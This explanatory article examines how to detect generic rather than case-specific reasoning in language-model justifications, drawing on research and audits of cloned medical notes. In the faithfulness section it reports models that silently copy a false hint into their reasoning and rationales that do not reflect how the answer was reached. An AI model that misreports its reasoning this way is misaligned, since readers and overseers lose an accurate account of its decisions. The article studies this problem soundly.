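# Detecting generic rather than case-specific reasoning in language model outputs

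## What makes a justification specific to a case?

Language models usually give reasons for their answers, such as why a patient needs a drug or why an essay earned its grade. These explanations tend to read well, but one that only says why people with an illness need a drug will fit nearly every patient with that illness. Medicine had a version of this problem before language models existed. Electronic health records made it easy to copy a note from one visit or patient to the next, and insurers and hospitals have had to work out how to recognize a note that could describe any patient.

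A case here is the particular facts that a justification should address, such as one patient's record or one submitted paper. A justification is the reasons that a model or a person writes to support an answer or decision, whether before or after giving it. It is generic if it would read the same, apart from inserted names and numbers, for many cases that differ in ways that matter. It is case-specific if its reasons depend on the facts that distinguish this case from similar ones. Two patients with the same illness, history and test results can properly get the same explanation, word for word, because their cases don't differ in ways that matter.

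### Chains of thought and progress notes

Many model justifications come as a chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which someone asks a model for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The model writes that it needs the third side, calculates it as 13 cm with the Pythagorean theorem, and adds the three sides to get 30 cm. Apart from the numbers, this text would fit any right triangle, which does no harm because the two legs determine the perimeter. But two patients can share every number that a standard argument uses and still need different arguments.

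The nearest medical equivalent is the progress note, which a clinician writes at a visit or on each day of a hospital stay. The usual format is SOAP (subjective, objective, assessment and plan), which *Evaluating Improvement in the Documentation of Patient Progress Notes* credits to the physician Lawrence Weed. According to *Leveraging Medical Knowledge Graphs Into Large Language Models for Diagnosis Prediction*, the subjective section holds the patient's own account of symptoms and history, and the objective section holds vital signs, laboratory results and examination findings. The assessment sums up the patient's condition that day, and the plan lists each problem with its treatment. The assessment and plan contain most of the justification, so generic writing does the most damage there. *Improving Medical Student Surgery Notes Through Near-Peer Targeted Education* quotes feedback telling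 a medical student that a plan that only recorded the chief complaints as resolved was "insufficient and generic".

### Two patients with the same stroke score

Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heart rhythm that lets clots form in the heart. A clot that reaches the brain causes a stroke. *Resumption of Direct Oral Anticoagulants After Gastrointestinal Bleeding in Atrial Fibrillation* (Jad Allah, Haider and colleagues, 2026) puts the risk of stroke at close to five times that of people with a normal rhythm. Anticoagulants, drugs that slow clotting, lower this risk but make bleeding more likely.

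To decide which patients with atrial fibrillation need an anticoagulant, doctors usually start with a score called CHA2DS2-VASc. It gives one point each for heart failure, hypertension, diabetes, vascular disease, female sex and age 65 to 74, and two points each for age 75 or more and an earlier stroke. *2023 Guideline for the Diagnosis and Management of Atrial Fibrillation* (Joglar, 2024) recommends an anticoagulant when the yearly risk of stroke is 2% or more, roughly a score of at least 2 in men and 3 in women.

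Two hypothetical men, Mr. Adams and Mr. Brown, are both 76 and have atrial fibrillation, hypertension and diabetes, so each scores 4. Mr. Adams has never had a serious bleed, but Mr. Brown had one three weeks ago, from a stomach ulcer, while taking the anticoagulant rivaroxaban. His doctors stopped the drug and sealed the ulcer, and he has not bled since.

None of this changes Mr. Brown's score, because CHA2DS2-VASc has no entry for previous bleeding, but it is relevant to the decision. Joglar wants doctors to balance the risk of stroke against the risk of bleeding, and warns that age and hypertension are little help because they raise both risks. A previous bleed is more informative because it points to bleeding in particular.

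Suppose a model recommends an anticoagulant for Mr. Brown. It could justify the recommendation in at least three ways.

- Score-only: "Atrial fibrillation raises the risk of stroke. This patient's score of 4 is above the threshold for treatment. The benefit of preventing a stroke outweighs the risk of bleeding, so he should take an anticoagulant."
- Passing-mention: "This patient had a gastrointestinal bleed three weeks ago. Atrial fibrillation raises the risk of stroke, and his score of 4 is above the threshold for treatment. The benefit of preventing a stroke outweighs the risk of bleeding, so he should take an anticoagulant."
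- Bleed-based: "This patient's score of 4 calls for an anticoagulant, but he bled from a stomach ulcer three weeks ago and a restart could set it off again. His doctors have sealed the ulcer and he has not bled since, so a stroke is now the greater danger. He should restart, on apixaban instead of rivaroxaban, with a drug to reduce stomach acid. If the ulcer were still bleeding, he should wait."

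The score-only text would apply to Mr. Adams unchanged. The passing-mention text would be false of him, but its argument would still be complete without its first sentence. The argument in the bleed-based text fails without the bleed. Even its choice of drug depends on the bleed, because Jad Allah and colleagues found rivaroxaban to be the only drug of its class with a clearly higher risk of a second bleed, and they favor apixaban for people who have already bled.

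### Three properties that come apart

An evaluator with thousands of justifications to check needs a more mechanical method than careful reading, and can look for three properties: distinctness, fit and responsiveness. A justification is distinct if it differs from what the model wrote for other cases, fits if it suits this case better than others, and is responsive if it changes when a relevant fact changes. It would be a mistake to measure only the easiest property and assume the other two, even though the bleed-based text has all three when compared with a sensible justification for Mr. Adams.

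Distinctness is the easiest to produce. Suppose the model gives Mr. Adams the score-only text and writes this for Mr. Brown: "When the upper chambers of the heart beat out of rhythm, blood can pool there and clot. With four points for age, blood pressure and diabetes, this man stands to gain more from a blood thinner than he risks." The two paragraphs share almost no phrases, but they make the same argument, and each would fit the other man's chart just as well.

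A justification can fit one particular case because of a detail that doesn't support its conclusion. The passing-mention text fits Mr. Brown but not Mr. Adams, though all but one of its sentences could appear in both records. Adding that he is a retired bus driver who lives with his daughter would tie the text more closely to him without supporting the conclusion.

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, report an example of text that fits a case without responding to it. They asked Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. The model produced a chain of thought about acute mountain sickness and correctly chose acetazolamide. When the researchers changed "acute" to "chronic", the new chain of thought was still about the acute condition, and the answer stayed the same.

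The unchanged answer is not necessarily the fault here. Two clinicians reviewed 197 questions that Xu and colleagues had edited in ways like this, and for 98.5% of them the original answer remained defensible. A fact can matter to the reasoning without overturning the conclusion, as Mr. Brown's bleed does. The trouble with the mountain sickness chain is that nothing in it registers the new condition. (How often models fail in this way is a matter for the tests that change facts on purpose.)

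Not every change in wording counts as a response to a new fact. If we told the model that Mr. Brown passed blood this morning, it could update the first sentence of the passing-mention text, leave the rest of the text and its argument unchanged, and still recommend starting the drug.

Responsiveness can also occur without the other two. Clinic software might store one paragraph on anticoagulants for patients who have never bled, another for those whose bleeding has stopped and a third for those who are still bleeding. Every patient whose bleeding has stopped gets the same text, so within that group it is neither distinct nor a better fit for one person than for another. But if a patient's bleeding status were different, the software would print a different argument with a different conclusion. By the definition above, the text is therefore not generic with respect to bleeding, though it may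 well be generic with respect to something the programmers left out, such as kidney function.

The software example also shows that distinctness and fit depend on which cases are compared. The passing-mention text looks tailored to Mr. Brown when he is compared with Mr. Adams. But it would fit Mr. Brown no better than a third man who also bled three weeks ago but whose doctors never found the source, while the bleed-based text would still fit only Mr. Brown. An evaluator who compares a patient only with people quite unlike him will therefore give credit to text that is barely specific to him.

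### Correct answers and faithful reasons

All three justifications for Mr. Brown reach the same answer, and on present evidence it is probably right. In *Early antithrombotic restart after gastrointestinal bleeding tied to fewer vascular events*, the American Gastroenterological Association summarizes a meta-analysis of 15 studies of anticoagulants. Among patients who restarted after a gastrointestinal bleed, 7% bled again within a year, compared with 5% of those who did not restart. But 6% of those who restarted had a major vascular event such as a stroke, compared with 13% of those who did not, and 15% died, compared with 26%.

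The timing seems reasonable too. *Restart anticoagulants by day 7 after GI bleed, study urges* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on INTERBLEED, a study of 3,814 adults with cardiovascular disease. Patients who restarted blood thinners 8 to 30 days after a bleed had 63% lower odds of a major cardiovascular event than those who stopped for good or waited more than 60 days. The case for restarting is decent, though nearly all of this evidence is observational. Jad Allah and colleagues point out that doctors tend not to restart the drugs in their sickest patients, which makes restarting look better than it is.

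The score-only text gives a generic reason for a correct answer. A grader who checks only the answer would give it full marks. But if Mr. Brown's ulcer were still bleeding, the same reasoning would lead to the same drug, even though giving it then would be dangerous.

A justification can also be case-specific and wrong. "He bled three weeks ago, so he must never take an anticoagulant again" depends entirely on his recent bleed, the fact that distinguishes Mr. Brown from Mr. Adams. But it is most likely wrong for a man with his stroke risk. Jad Allah and colleagues consider permanent discontinuation hard to justify when stroke risk is high.

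Faithfulness is a separate property, which concerns whether the stated reasons are the ones that produced the answer. Barez and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they combined to guide the decision. They use the triangle example again to show a failure. If the question includes a false hint that the three sides sum to 32 cm, a model may copy 32 into its last step without mentioning the hint, so that the figure looks like the result of a calculation.

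They also keep faithfulness apart from sound reasoning. A model can reason badly, and a faithful account of bad reasoning will contain the mistakes.

"Faithful" can cause confusion because, as *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes, some researchers also call an output faithful when it agrees with the text the user supplied. The passing-mention text is faithful to Mr. Brown's record in that sense, since everything it reports about him is true, but it may not reflect how the model reached its answer. From here on, "faithful" means only that a text reflects how the model reached its answer.

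A justification can therefore have either specificity or faithfulness without the other. If the model used only the score, the score-only text is generic but faithful, because it accurately reports shallow reasoning. The bleed-based text could be unfaithful however good it is. For example, the prompt might have included the line "the consultant wants to restart", and the model might have adopted that view and then composed a good argument for it. *State over Tokens* (2025) describes how reasoning text can present a valid path to the solution without being the path the model took. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) concludes that a plausible rationale earns a model credit for generating rationales, not for explaining its decision.

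Xu and colleagues call a chain of thought "decorative" when it does not drive the answer. This is a weaker charge than unfaithfulness, because a decorative chain doesn't necessarily misdescribe what did drive the answer. It can also help a reader check the answer.

Specificity differs from faithfulness partly in what an evaluator can observe. Anyone with the record and some medical knowledge can see that the score-only text ignores Mr. Brown's bleed. Researchers can't directly observe how the model decided, so they rely on indirect tests of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cautions that these tests rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions. Specificity is a more modest requirement, but it is still useful because a doctor who reads the score-only text can't tell whether the recommendation took the bleed into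 account.

### The comparison with cloned notes

Medical auditors have a similar requirement. Palmetto GBA, a contractor that processes claims for Medicare, the US public insurance program for older people, describes cloning in *Medical Record Cloning* (2024) as documentation that is the same from one patient to the next. It would not expect every patient to have exactly the same problem and symptoms and to need exactly the same treatment. A note must be specific to the patient and their situation at the time of the visit, or Palmetto GBA can refuse to pay. It also uses the term for text that a clinician pastes from an earlier note into a new one, and it does not accept an old note with a new date as a record of the visit.

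Copy-forward, the pasting of earlier text into later notes for the same patient, can leave text that is specific to the patient but out of date. *Detecting clinically relevant new information in clinical notes across specialties and settings* (Zhang, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2017) describes a case in which an admission note said a patient would receive heparin, an anticoagulant, to prevent clots. Clinicians copied the sentence into the notes for four days in a row, but nobody ordered the right preventive treatment. The patient later returned to the hospital with a clot in the lungs.

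Some people in medical billing already put model-written notes in the same category as cloned ones. In *Why AI-Generated Notes Pose the Same Risks as Chart Cloning*, an ICD10monitor opinion piece without data, compliance specialist Timothy Powell argues that a polished but generic note will arouse the same suspicion as an obvious copy and paste, and that stock openings repeated across visits will give such notes away. He is right about the resemblance, but probably too confident that auditors will always spot the notes easily.

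When a clinician clones a note, the original is in the record, and software can find it by comparing strings of words. A model writes new text each time. It may repeat stock phrases, as Powell expects, but it can also reword the same argument for each patient, as in the two paragraphs above about pooled blood and stroke scores, and then software has no original to find.

Better synonym matching does not obviously solve this. Zhang and colleagues tried to improve their detector of new information in notes by making it account for terms that can be equivalent, such as "heart" and "cardiac". It caught 87% of the new information, up from 85%, but its precision fell slightly and its overall performance did not improve. That test used clinicians' notes, where much of the repetition is literal copying. To catch a reworded version of the score-only argument, a detector would have to recognize that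 two paragraphs give the same reasons and omit the same bleed.

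## How is copying in medical records measured, and how much has been found?

Researchers usually measure copying by comparing each note with earlier ones. Most report redundancy, the share of a note's text that already appears in earlier notes. Zhang, Pakhomov and colleagues, in *Evaluating Measures of Redundancy in Clinical Texts* (2011), point out that this share depends on the direction of the comparison. If today's note repeats all of yesterday's and adds the same amount of new text, redundancy is 50% when today's note is compared with yesterday's, but 100% when yesterday's is compared with today's.

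Researchers also have to decide which earlier notes to use and how closely two passages must match for the second to count as a repeat, and their choices have varied widely.

### Aligning two notes

A simple way to compare two notes is to count the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. Alignment programs compute this number, called the Levenshtein edit distance. Turning "hemoglobin stable overnight" into "hemoglobin falling overnight" takes one word substitution, so the other two words count as repeated.

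In 2010, Wrenn and colleagues measured redundancy in 1,670 notes from 100 hospital stays. *Redundancy in electronic health record corpora* (Cohen, Elhadad and Elhadad, 2013) describes their method as aligning the notes line by line. They found 78% redundancy in sign-out notes, which doctors write for the colleague taking over, and 54% in progress notes. Admission notes had a 30% overlap with the patient's other notes. Redundancy rose the longer a patient stayed.

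Aligning whole notes from start to finish can miss copied text when a section moves. If a doctor puts the assessment above the lab results one day and below them the next, the program can line up only one of the two sections, even if neither has changed. In their 2011 study, Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by splitting each sentence into overlapping five-word frames. They compared every frame with all the frames of an earlier sentence, kept the best match for each, and averaged the results.

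They also checked their scores against human judgment, which Wrenn's group had not done. Two physicians read 250 pairs of sentences and rated how much of the information in one sentence was also in the other. The new method's scores correlated with the average rating at 0.82, compared with 0.76 for the older method. The two physicians' ratings correlated with each other at 0.87, so there was little room left for improvement. This is decent evidence that the program measures repeated information, but the physicians did not judge whether the repetition was appropriate.

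Cohen and colleagues used local alignment, which finds the best-matching stretches of two long texts, on the records of patients with chronic kidney disease. The method is sensitive to word order. In their example, two sentences about a patient with abdominal pain and an inflamed gallbladder contain the same words, but "acute" describes the inflammation in one and the pain in the other. The two score only 73% on alignment.

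On average, 29% of a note aligned with another note of the same patient, but few pairs were near that average. About 37% of pairs were 40% to 100% similar, and most of the rest had little or no text in common.

They also counted repeated medical concepts. Software replaced each medical term with a code from a standard vocabulary, so different names for the same disease counted as one concept. In a collection with only the last note for each patient, the counts followed the pattern of ordinary text, in which a few concepts are very common and most are rare. When the researchers included all of a patient's main clinical notes, more concepts appeared four to eight times than once. These counts show that a collection is repetitive, but not that anyone copied text, because every note about a patient with kidney disease should mention the disease.

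The largest alignment study, *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* (Rule, Bedrick and colleagues, 2021), compared each note only with the last one that the same author had written for the same patient. It counted the words that appeared in the same order in both. Across 1,052,445 notes from an academic medical center in Oregon, median redundancy rose from 47.9% in 2009 to 58.8% in 2018, when it was above 50% in 38 of the 46 specialties. Median note length rose from 401 words to 642 over the same period.

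### Searching for runs of identical words

Another approach is to look only for long passages that match word for word. ECRI's *Copy/Paste* (2015), a review from a US patient safety organization, describes an early example from the Veterans Affairs (VA) health system. In 2003 Hammond and colleagues searched 12 years of progress notes for 1,479 patients to find pairs of documents containing the same 40 or more consecutive words. Only 9% of notes contained copied text by this rule. People had done 63% of the copying, and the rest was machine artifact.

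Two documents are very unlikely to share 40 words in a row by accident, but the 40-word rule misses short copied plans and copied text that has been edited every few lines. Weir and colleagues read 1,891 inpatient notes at a VA hospital by hand and found copied material in nearly 20%. The two studies used different notes, so the match length may not explain the whole difference between their results.

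Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, used a much shorter run of 10 words. Their program checks whether the first ten words of a note appear, in the same order, earlier in that note or in any earlier note for the same patient. If they do, it marks all ten as duplicate. It then does the same for words 2 to 11, and so on to the end of the note.

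They ran this program on every note that the Penn Medicine health system produced for adult patients from 2015 to 2020, a total of 104 million notes and 33 billion words. Of these words, 50.1% duplicated earlier text about the same patient. The researchers traced each duplicate to the most recent earlier note that contained it, and found that 54.1% of the duplicated text came from the same author and 45.9% from someone else.

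The duplicate share rose from 33.0% for notes written in 2015 to 54.2% for those written in 2020. Part of the rise probably comes from the method. The collection begins in January 2015, so the program had very little earlier text to compare with the first notes, but by 2020 it could search up to five years of a patient's record. Rule and colleagues avoided most of this problem by always comparing with one earlier note, and they found a slower rise of 10.9 percentage points in nine years. Copying did increase, but probably more slowly than the Penn figures suggest.

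### A worked example with one changed word

Suppose that Mr. Brown's doctor writes this 40-word note.

"A patient with atrial fibrillation, hypertension and diabetes bled from a stomach ulcer three weeks ago while taking rivaroxaban. The ulcer is not bleeding after endoscopic treatment. Stroke risk remains high. The plan is to start apixaban and continue the acid-reducing drug."

The next day the ulcer bleeds again. The doctor copies the note forward and changes "not" to "now", so the second sentence reads "the ulcer is now bleeding". The plan is still to start an anticoagulant, which is now dangerous.

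A 40-word note has 31 ten-word windows. The changed word is the 25th, so the ten windows that begin at words 16 to 25 contain it and don't match the earlier note. The other 21 windows match, and together they cover the first 24 words and the last 15. The program therefore marks 39 of the 40 words as duplicate, a score of 97.5%. The same edit in a 294-word note, the median length for physicians at Penn, would give a score of 99.7%.

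The score would also have been 97.5% if the doctor had kept "not" and changed "remains high" to "stays high", because the calculation gives a synonym the same weight as an edit that reports a new hemorrhage.

Suppose the doctor notices the problem and also changes "start apixaban" to "delay apixaban". Only one more word is different, but the score falls to 60%. Six unchanged words lie between the two edits and eight follow the second, so neither stretch can hold a ten-word window. All 14 therefore count as new, along with the two words the doctor changed. Two synonyms in the same positions would have produced the same score, so the drop is not evidence that the note is safer.

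If the doctor replaced words 10, 20, 30 and 40 with synonyms, every window would contain a replaced word. The score would be 0%, even though 36 of the 40 words would be unchanged.

Other rules give other answers for the same edits to Mr. Brown's note:

| Rule | "Not" becomes "now" | "Start" also becomes "delay" |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the same order as in the last note | 97.5% | 95% |
| Words in a matching ten-word window | 97.5% | 60% |
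| Sentences identical to earlier ones | 75% | 50% |
| Runs of at least 40 identical words | no copying | no copying |

### Logging where each character came from

Some record systems log how each character entered a note. These logs can distinguish pasted text from retyped text, which a comparison of texts can't do. *Characterizing the Source of Text in Electronic Health Record Progress Notes*, a 2017 research letter by Wang and colleagues, used such a log to study 23,630 hospital notes by 460 students and doctors.

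A log of how text was entered in a medical note can sort its characters into three groups: manual, copied and imported. The note's author typed the manual characters. Copied characters come from the author's previous note or another source, such as an imaging report. Imported characters come from a template or an automatic link that fills in data such as the day's vital signs. ECRI (2017) reports that in a typical note, 18% of the text was manual, 46% was copied and 36% was imported.

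*How Original: Characterizing the Source of Text in Progress Notes*, a conference abstract on the same number of notes, gives slightly different averages of 50% copied and 33% imported. In that abstract, residents (doctors still in specialty training) typed 11.8% of their text, hospitalists (fully trained hospital doctors) typed 14.1%, and medical students typed 16.2%. All three figures are below the overall average of 18%, so they are presumably medians.

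Logs covering the last two years of Rule and colleagues' outpatient study show how much copying and redundancy can differ. In 2018, note writers pasted 14.7% of the text in an average note and typed 29.4%, while templates supplied 55.9%. Median redundancy that year was 58.8%, and pasting can't account for most of it. A template that prints the same headings and standard phrases at every visit produces redundant notes even if nobody copies text.

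The newest measurements come from an intensive care unit at the same Oregon center. Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation*, analyzed the logs of 60,127 notes from 2017 to 2022. Over those years, the copied share of residents' notes rose from 42% to 56%, and the typed share fell from 18% to 9%. Notes by attending physicians, who supervise the residents, were far shorter and showed no significant change in copying. Even these data come almost entirely from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

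Logs are the best evidence of how a note was written, but they are poor evidence of whether its reasoning is generic. If a doctor types the same memorized argument into fifty charts, none of that text is logged as copied. A note can also be mostly copied yet contain careful reasoning, for example when a doctor pastes in a scan report and writes two sentences about it.

### Why the percentages are not comparable

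Tsou, Lehmann and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Practices for Copy and Paste in the EHR*, reviewed the research up to early 2015 and found copying rates from about 11% to 82% of notes. Definitions of copying varied widely, and some researchers gave none. The 11% figure comes from a study of outpatient notes that did not define copying. The 82% figure comes from Thornton and colleagues, who examined only the assessment and plan in residents' intensive care notes. Their software matched phrases of more than four words, and they counted a note as copied if at least 20% of its text matched.

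Both of these figures are shares of notes, while Steinkamp's 50.1% is a share of words. If every note at a hospital repeated one old paragraph, 100% of its notes would contain copied text, but the share of copied words might still be low. Shares of notes also count lightly and heavily copied notes the same. Weir's group found 372 notes with copied material at the VA, and only six of them were copies without any changes.

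Researchers report different shares of duplicated text because they compare each note with different reference text. Rule and colleagues used one earlier note by one author. Steinkamp and colleagues used everything anyone had written about the patient since 2015, plus the earlier part of the same note. Adding reference text can raise the measured share but never lower it. In the Penn data, the duplicate share approached 60% in the records with the most notes.

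Requiring a shorter match catches more edited copies, but also more standard phrases that two authors wrote independently. In the 2011 study by Zhang and colleagues, scores with four-word frames correlated slightly better with the physicians' judgments (0.83) than scores with ten-word frames (0.80). But those frames tolerate mismatched words, so the result doesn't settle the best length for an exact match.

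Templates may be the largest source of confusion. Cohen and colleagues left out note types made up mostly of template text because these are redundant by design. Their 29% figure would surely have been higher if they had kept those notes. The Penn program counted template text whenever it recurred, and its creators acknowledge that some of the apparent copying between authors may come from shared templates.

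*Comparative Analysis of Japanese Clinical Note Styles* (2026) compares notes by physicians and language models on identical psychiatric cases. It uses "redundancy" to mean repetition within a single text rather than overlap with earlier notes. Its measures include the proportion of different words and how much a file shrinks when compressed. The score-only justification for Mr. Brown is generic, but it would do well on such measures because it contains little repetition.

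There is no good answer to what percentage of medical notes is copied, but it is safer to say that in large American health systems, around half of the text in a typical progress note already appears in the patient's record. Trends within one study are more reliable than differences between studies, provided the reference text stays the same.

### Looking for new or outdated information

A doctor who opens a long record mostly wants to know what has changed. In 2017, Zhang and colleagues described a detector that searches for clinically relevant new information instead of repetition.

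The program first removes common words such as "the" and treats different forms of a word as the same. Hand-written rules then discard headers and signatures and always keep vital signs. The program builds a statistical model of the pairs of neighboring words in the patient's earlier notes. It marks a sentence in the latest note as new if the sentence contains pairs that are improbable under the model.

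To test it, the researchers asked four final-year medical students to mark the relevant new information in 591 progress notes from 40 hospital admissions. The students agreed on 68% of sentences. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.53, which is only moderate. A resident physician then settled the disagreements.

The detector caught most of the new information, but its precision was only 0.62, meaning that nearly four in ten of the sentences it marked were not relevant new information. Some false alarms were administrative text, such as a remark that the doctor spent 15 minutes face to face with the patient. Others were sentences of debatable relevance, such as "No acute events overnight", which could be filler or could mean that a very sick patient has started to improve.

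The researchers then ran the detector on more than 135,000 notes for 500 transplant patients and counted the sentences without relevant new information. By this measure, redundancy was 61% in outpatient notes and 68% in inpatient notes. It was highest in pediatrics, at 75%, and lower in surgery, at 55%. These estimates are rough because the detector often marked sentences wrongly.

Mr. Brown's notes would be hard for a detector of this kind. Many standard lists of common words include both "not" and "now". A program that removed them would reduce both versions of the sentence to something like "endoscopic treatment ulcer bleeding" and find nothing new. A better program would mark the sentence about the bleeding. But the dangerous sentence is the plan, and a search for new information will miss it because it hasn't changed.

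Grattan and colleagues looked directly for outdated text. One reviewer took 173 notes written by residents in 2022, hid everything except the copied text, and compared that text with test results, medication records and orders from the 24 hours before each note was final. In one note, the copied words "No new imaging" were two days old, and the patient had since had two X-rays. The reviewer found 521 errors in 149 of the notes, and 86% of the errors were in the assessment and plan.

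Most of the errors (61%) were omissions, such as an antibiotic that the patient was receiving but the plan did not mention. The reviewer had hidden the typed and template text, so some of the missing facts may have been there. Outdated statements made up only 11% of the errors. They were also the only type that became more common as the copied share of a note rose, and the correlation was weak (0.22). The percentage of copied text is therefore a poor guide to the number of mistakes in a note.

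### Comparisons between patients

Nearly all of these measurements compare a patient's notes with that patient's earlier notes. Generic reasoning shows up mainly in comparisons between different patients, where the usual scores can be badly misleading.

Suppose that a doctor puts the score-only text into Mr. Adams's chart and then into Mr. Brown's. If neither chart contained it before, the Penn program would find no duplicate text in either. But if Mr. Brown's doctor wrote the bleed-based text and copied it forward for a week, it would score 100% every day after the first. The score would be highest for the only argument that depends on Mr. Brown's own history. (Steinkamp's group thinks that clinicians often have good reasons for this kind of repetition.)

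Cohen and colleagues, unusually, compared notes from different patients. Redundancy between two patients' notes of the same type averaged 2.9%, with a maximum of 8%, compared with 29% between notes from the same patient. They found this surprising because all the patients shared at least one chronic disease. They concluded that the repetition within each record came mostly from copying and pasting, since similar medical content would have made different patients' notes alike too.

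Turchin and colleagues used the same logic in a study that ECRI summarizes. They examined statements recording that a doctor had advised a patient with diabetes on diet, exercise or weight. About 5% were identical to a statement in the same doctor's previous note for that patient. The identical statements could have come from a template, so they checked how often doctors used the same wording for other patients. Repeats were far more common within one patient's record than across patients (3.0 compared with 0.09), which pointed to copying.

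Both comparisons are good evidence about where repeated text comes from, but only weak evidence that doctors reasoned about each patient separately. This is because Cohen's group had set aside the template notes, where identical wording for different patients is most likely, and because alignment gives a low score to a reworded version of the same argument.

An average over pairs of patients can also hide a group of identical notes. If 50 patients out of 1,000 had the same note, pairs among those 50 would make up only about 0.25% of all possible pairs, so the average would barely change. Cohen's maximum of 8% rules out identical notes among the pairs compared.

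Recent advice on measuring copying still focuses on one patient's record at a time. *From Sentiment to Signal* (2026), a review of AI methods that read intensive care notes, cites an audit in which 92.7% of residents' progress notes contained copied content. It recommends that researchers report how similar consecutive notes are, both for the same author and across authors, and how much of each note came from a template. The recommended measures do not include a comparison between patients, which is needed to detect cloning as Palmetto GBA describes it.

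## What do auditors find when they look for cloned notes?

Auditors read medical notes to decide whether a provider should have been paid. To be paid in the United States, a clinic sends the insurer a claim listing codes for the services it provided. Nobody from the insurer saw the visit, so the note is the main evidence that the service took place and matched the code.

Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes or disabilities, makes this explicit. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Wisconsin Made at Least $18.5 Million in Improper Fee-For-Service Medicaid Payments* (2025) sets out the federal rules. Providers must keep records that fully disclose the extent of their services, and a payment is allowable only if adequate records exist when the clinic files the claim. (The Office of Inspector General, or OIG, audits the spending of HHS, the US Department of Health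 and Human Services.)

A note that could describe any visit doesn't meet this need. Suppose a therapist writes "Patient doing well, continue plan" after each of 12 sessions. The 12th note would read the same if that session had ended early or never happened.

In a December 2015 fact sheet, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare and oversees Medicaid, warned therapists to watch for cloned notes because these "may not reflect the uniqueness of the encounter". The warning is cautious, since two visits can be alike.

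### What hospitals and contractors could detect

OIG first looked at how well anyone could catch copying in electronic records. For *Not All Recommended Fraud Safeguards Have Been Implemented in Hospital EHR Technology* (2013), it surveyed 864 hospitals that Medicare had paid for adopting such records, and 95% replied. Only 24% had a policy on copying and pasting. Of those policies, 61% left it to the person pasting to confirm that the text was accurate, and 21% required a citation of the original source. About half of all the hospitals said they could not restrict or adjust the copy-paste feature.

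System logs could have helped, but only 44% of hospitals had logs that recorded how text entered a note. The same share said they could delete their logs. OIG visited eight hospitals, and none used the logs to look for fraud. Staff used them to protect privacy, for example by checking who had opened a celebrity's record.

OIG did not verify the hospitals' answers. At the time, only 4% of hospitals had fully moved their doctors' progress notes to electronic form, so these figures predate most of the copying that later studies measured.

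A month later, OIG's *CMS and Its Contractors Have Adopted Few Program Integrity Practices* (2014) covered the 18 contractors that pay Medicare's claims, recover its mistaken payments and investigate fraud. Nine said they could identify copied language in electronic records. Fifteen said they could identify overdocumentation, which means adding false or irrelevant text to make a record seem to support a more expensive service. Some record systems make this easy by filling in template fields automatically or producing long passages from one ticked box. Only three contractors used system logs in their reviews, and only two had received guidance from CMS on copied language.

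OIG attributes the gap between nine and fifteen to the fact that a reviewer can see overdocumentation in the record for a single claim, but may have to compare several claims from one patient or provider to find copied language. Someone who grades a model's justifications one at a time has the same difficulty. For example, the score-only text for Mr. Brown looks reasonable until the grader sees the same text in Mr. Adams's chart.

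Electronic records also removed some older clues, such as handwriting. All six contractors that specialize in fraud said they could spot copied language on paper, but only three could do so in electronic records.

### The Wisconsin audit

In OIG's recent audits of autism therapy, reviewers read the session notes. The audits covered applied behavior analysis, a common therapy that aims to improve a child's social and communication skills, often in sessions that last several hours a day. Wisconsin's Medicaid payments for it rose from $39.9 million in 2018 to $53.7 million in 2022, and OIG checked whether the payments followed the rules.

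OIG drew a random sample of 100 enrollee-months from 2021 and 2022. An enrollee-month is all the Medicaid payments for one child's therapy in one month. The sample covered 98 children and 22 facilities. OIG's staff compared the session notes with the claims but did not ask a medical reviewer whether the children needed the therapy.

Auditors found identical notes on multiple days in seven of the 100 enrollee-months, from five facilities. In one case that OIG describes in detail, someone had pasted in figures from earlier sessions, such as the number of times the child asked for something or the number of episodes of aggression. The notes also repeated play activities, including a game of Barbie with the technician. The exact repeats of behavior counts are much harder to believe than the repeated play, since a child might well play with the same doll every day. Therapists also use these counts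 to judge whether the treatment is working.

Seven is probably an undercount. OIG doesn't mention text-matching software in its description of its methods, so reviewers may have missed copied notes that were lightly edited. The finding also covers only notes repeated on different days in one child's record. OIG reports no comparison between the notes of different children, although the sample included several children from some facilities.

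Many more notes had too little detail. In all 100 enrollee-months, the session notes potentially lacked a complete description of the services, such as which techniques the therapist used and how. One note contained no data and described "a very good day" on which the child got along with his friends and made good progress with a program on the days of the week. Apart from that program, the note would suit almost any child on a good day. A search for duplicates would miss it if the technician wrote an equally vague note in different words the next day.

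The clearest test concerned the billing code for "protocol modification", which a supervisor or therapist can use for resolving a problem with a child's treatment plan or changing the plan. Of the 95 enrollee-months that included this code, 75 had session notes that showed no problem resolved and no change made. One supervisor wrote "no modifications needed at this time". Another saw no barriers to progress and planned to "continue with current targets".

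These notes are not necessarily generic. "No modifications needed" may accurately describe that session, but it contradicts the claim for payment. A model's justification can fail in the same way when its reasons are specific to the case but support an answer other than the one the model gives.

### How firm are these findings?

The figure of 75 depends on how one reads the billing code. In 2019, a coalition of industry groups advised that a supervisor could bill the code for observing a technician to see whether the plan was effective, even if the supervisor changed nothing. Wisconsin accepted OIG's findings about missing signatures, missing notes and excess hours, but rejected this one without explaining why. OIG kept the finding.

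The figure of 100 is weaker because Wisconsin's rules required an accurate and complete description of each service, but the state had never specified how detailed a session note should be. OIG therefore could not conclude that the notes broke the rules, which is why it wrote "potentially". It estimated that the state had made at least $18.5 million in improper payments, and classed another $94.3 million as potentially improper.

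Even without the finding about incomplete descriptions, the check for required content flagged 75 of 95 enrollee-months, while the check for identical text flagged seven of 100. A duplicate check can find only reused text, but a content check can find a fault in a single note if someone has first written down what the note must contain.

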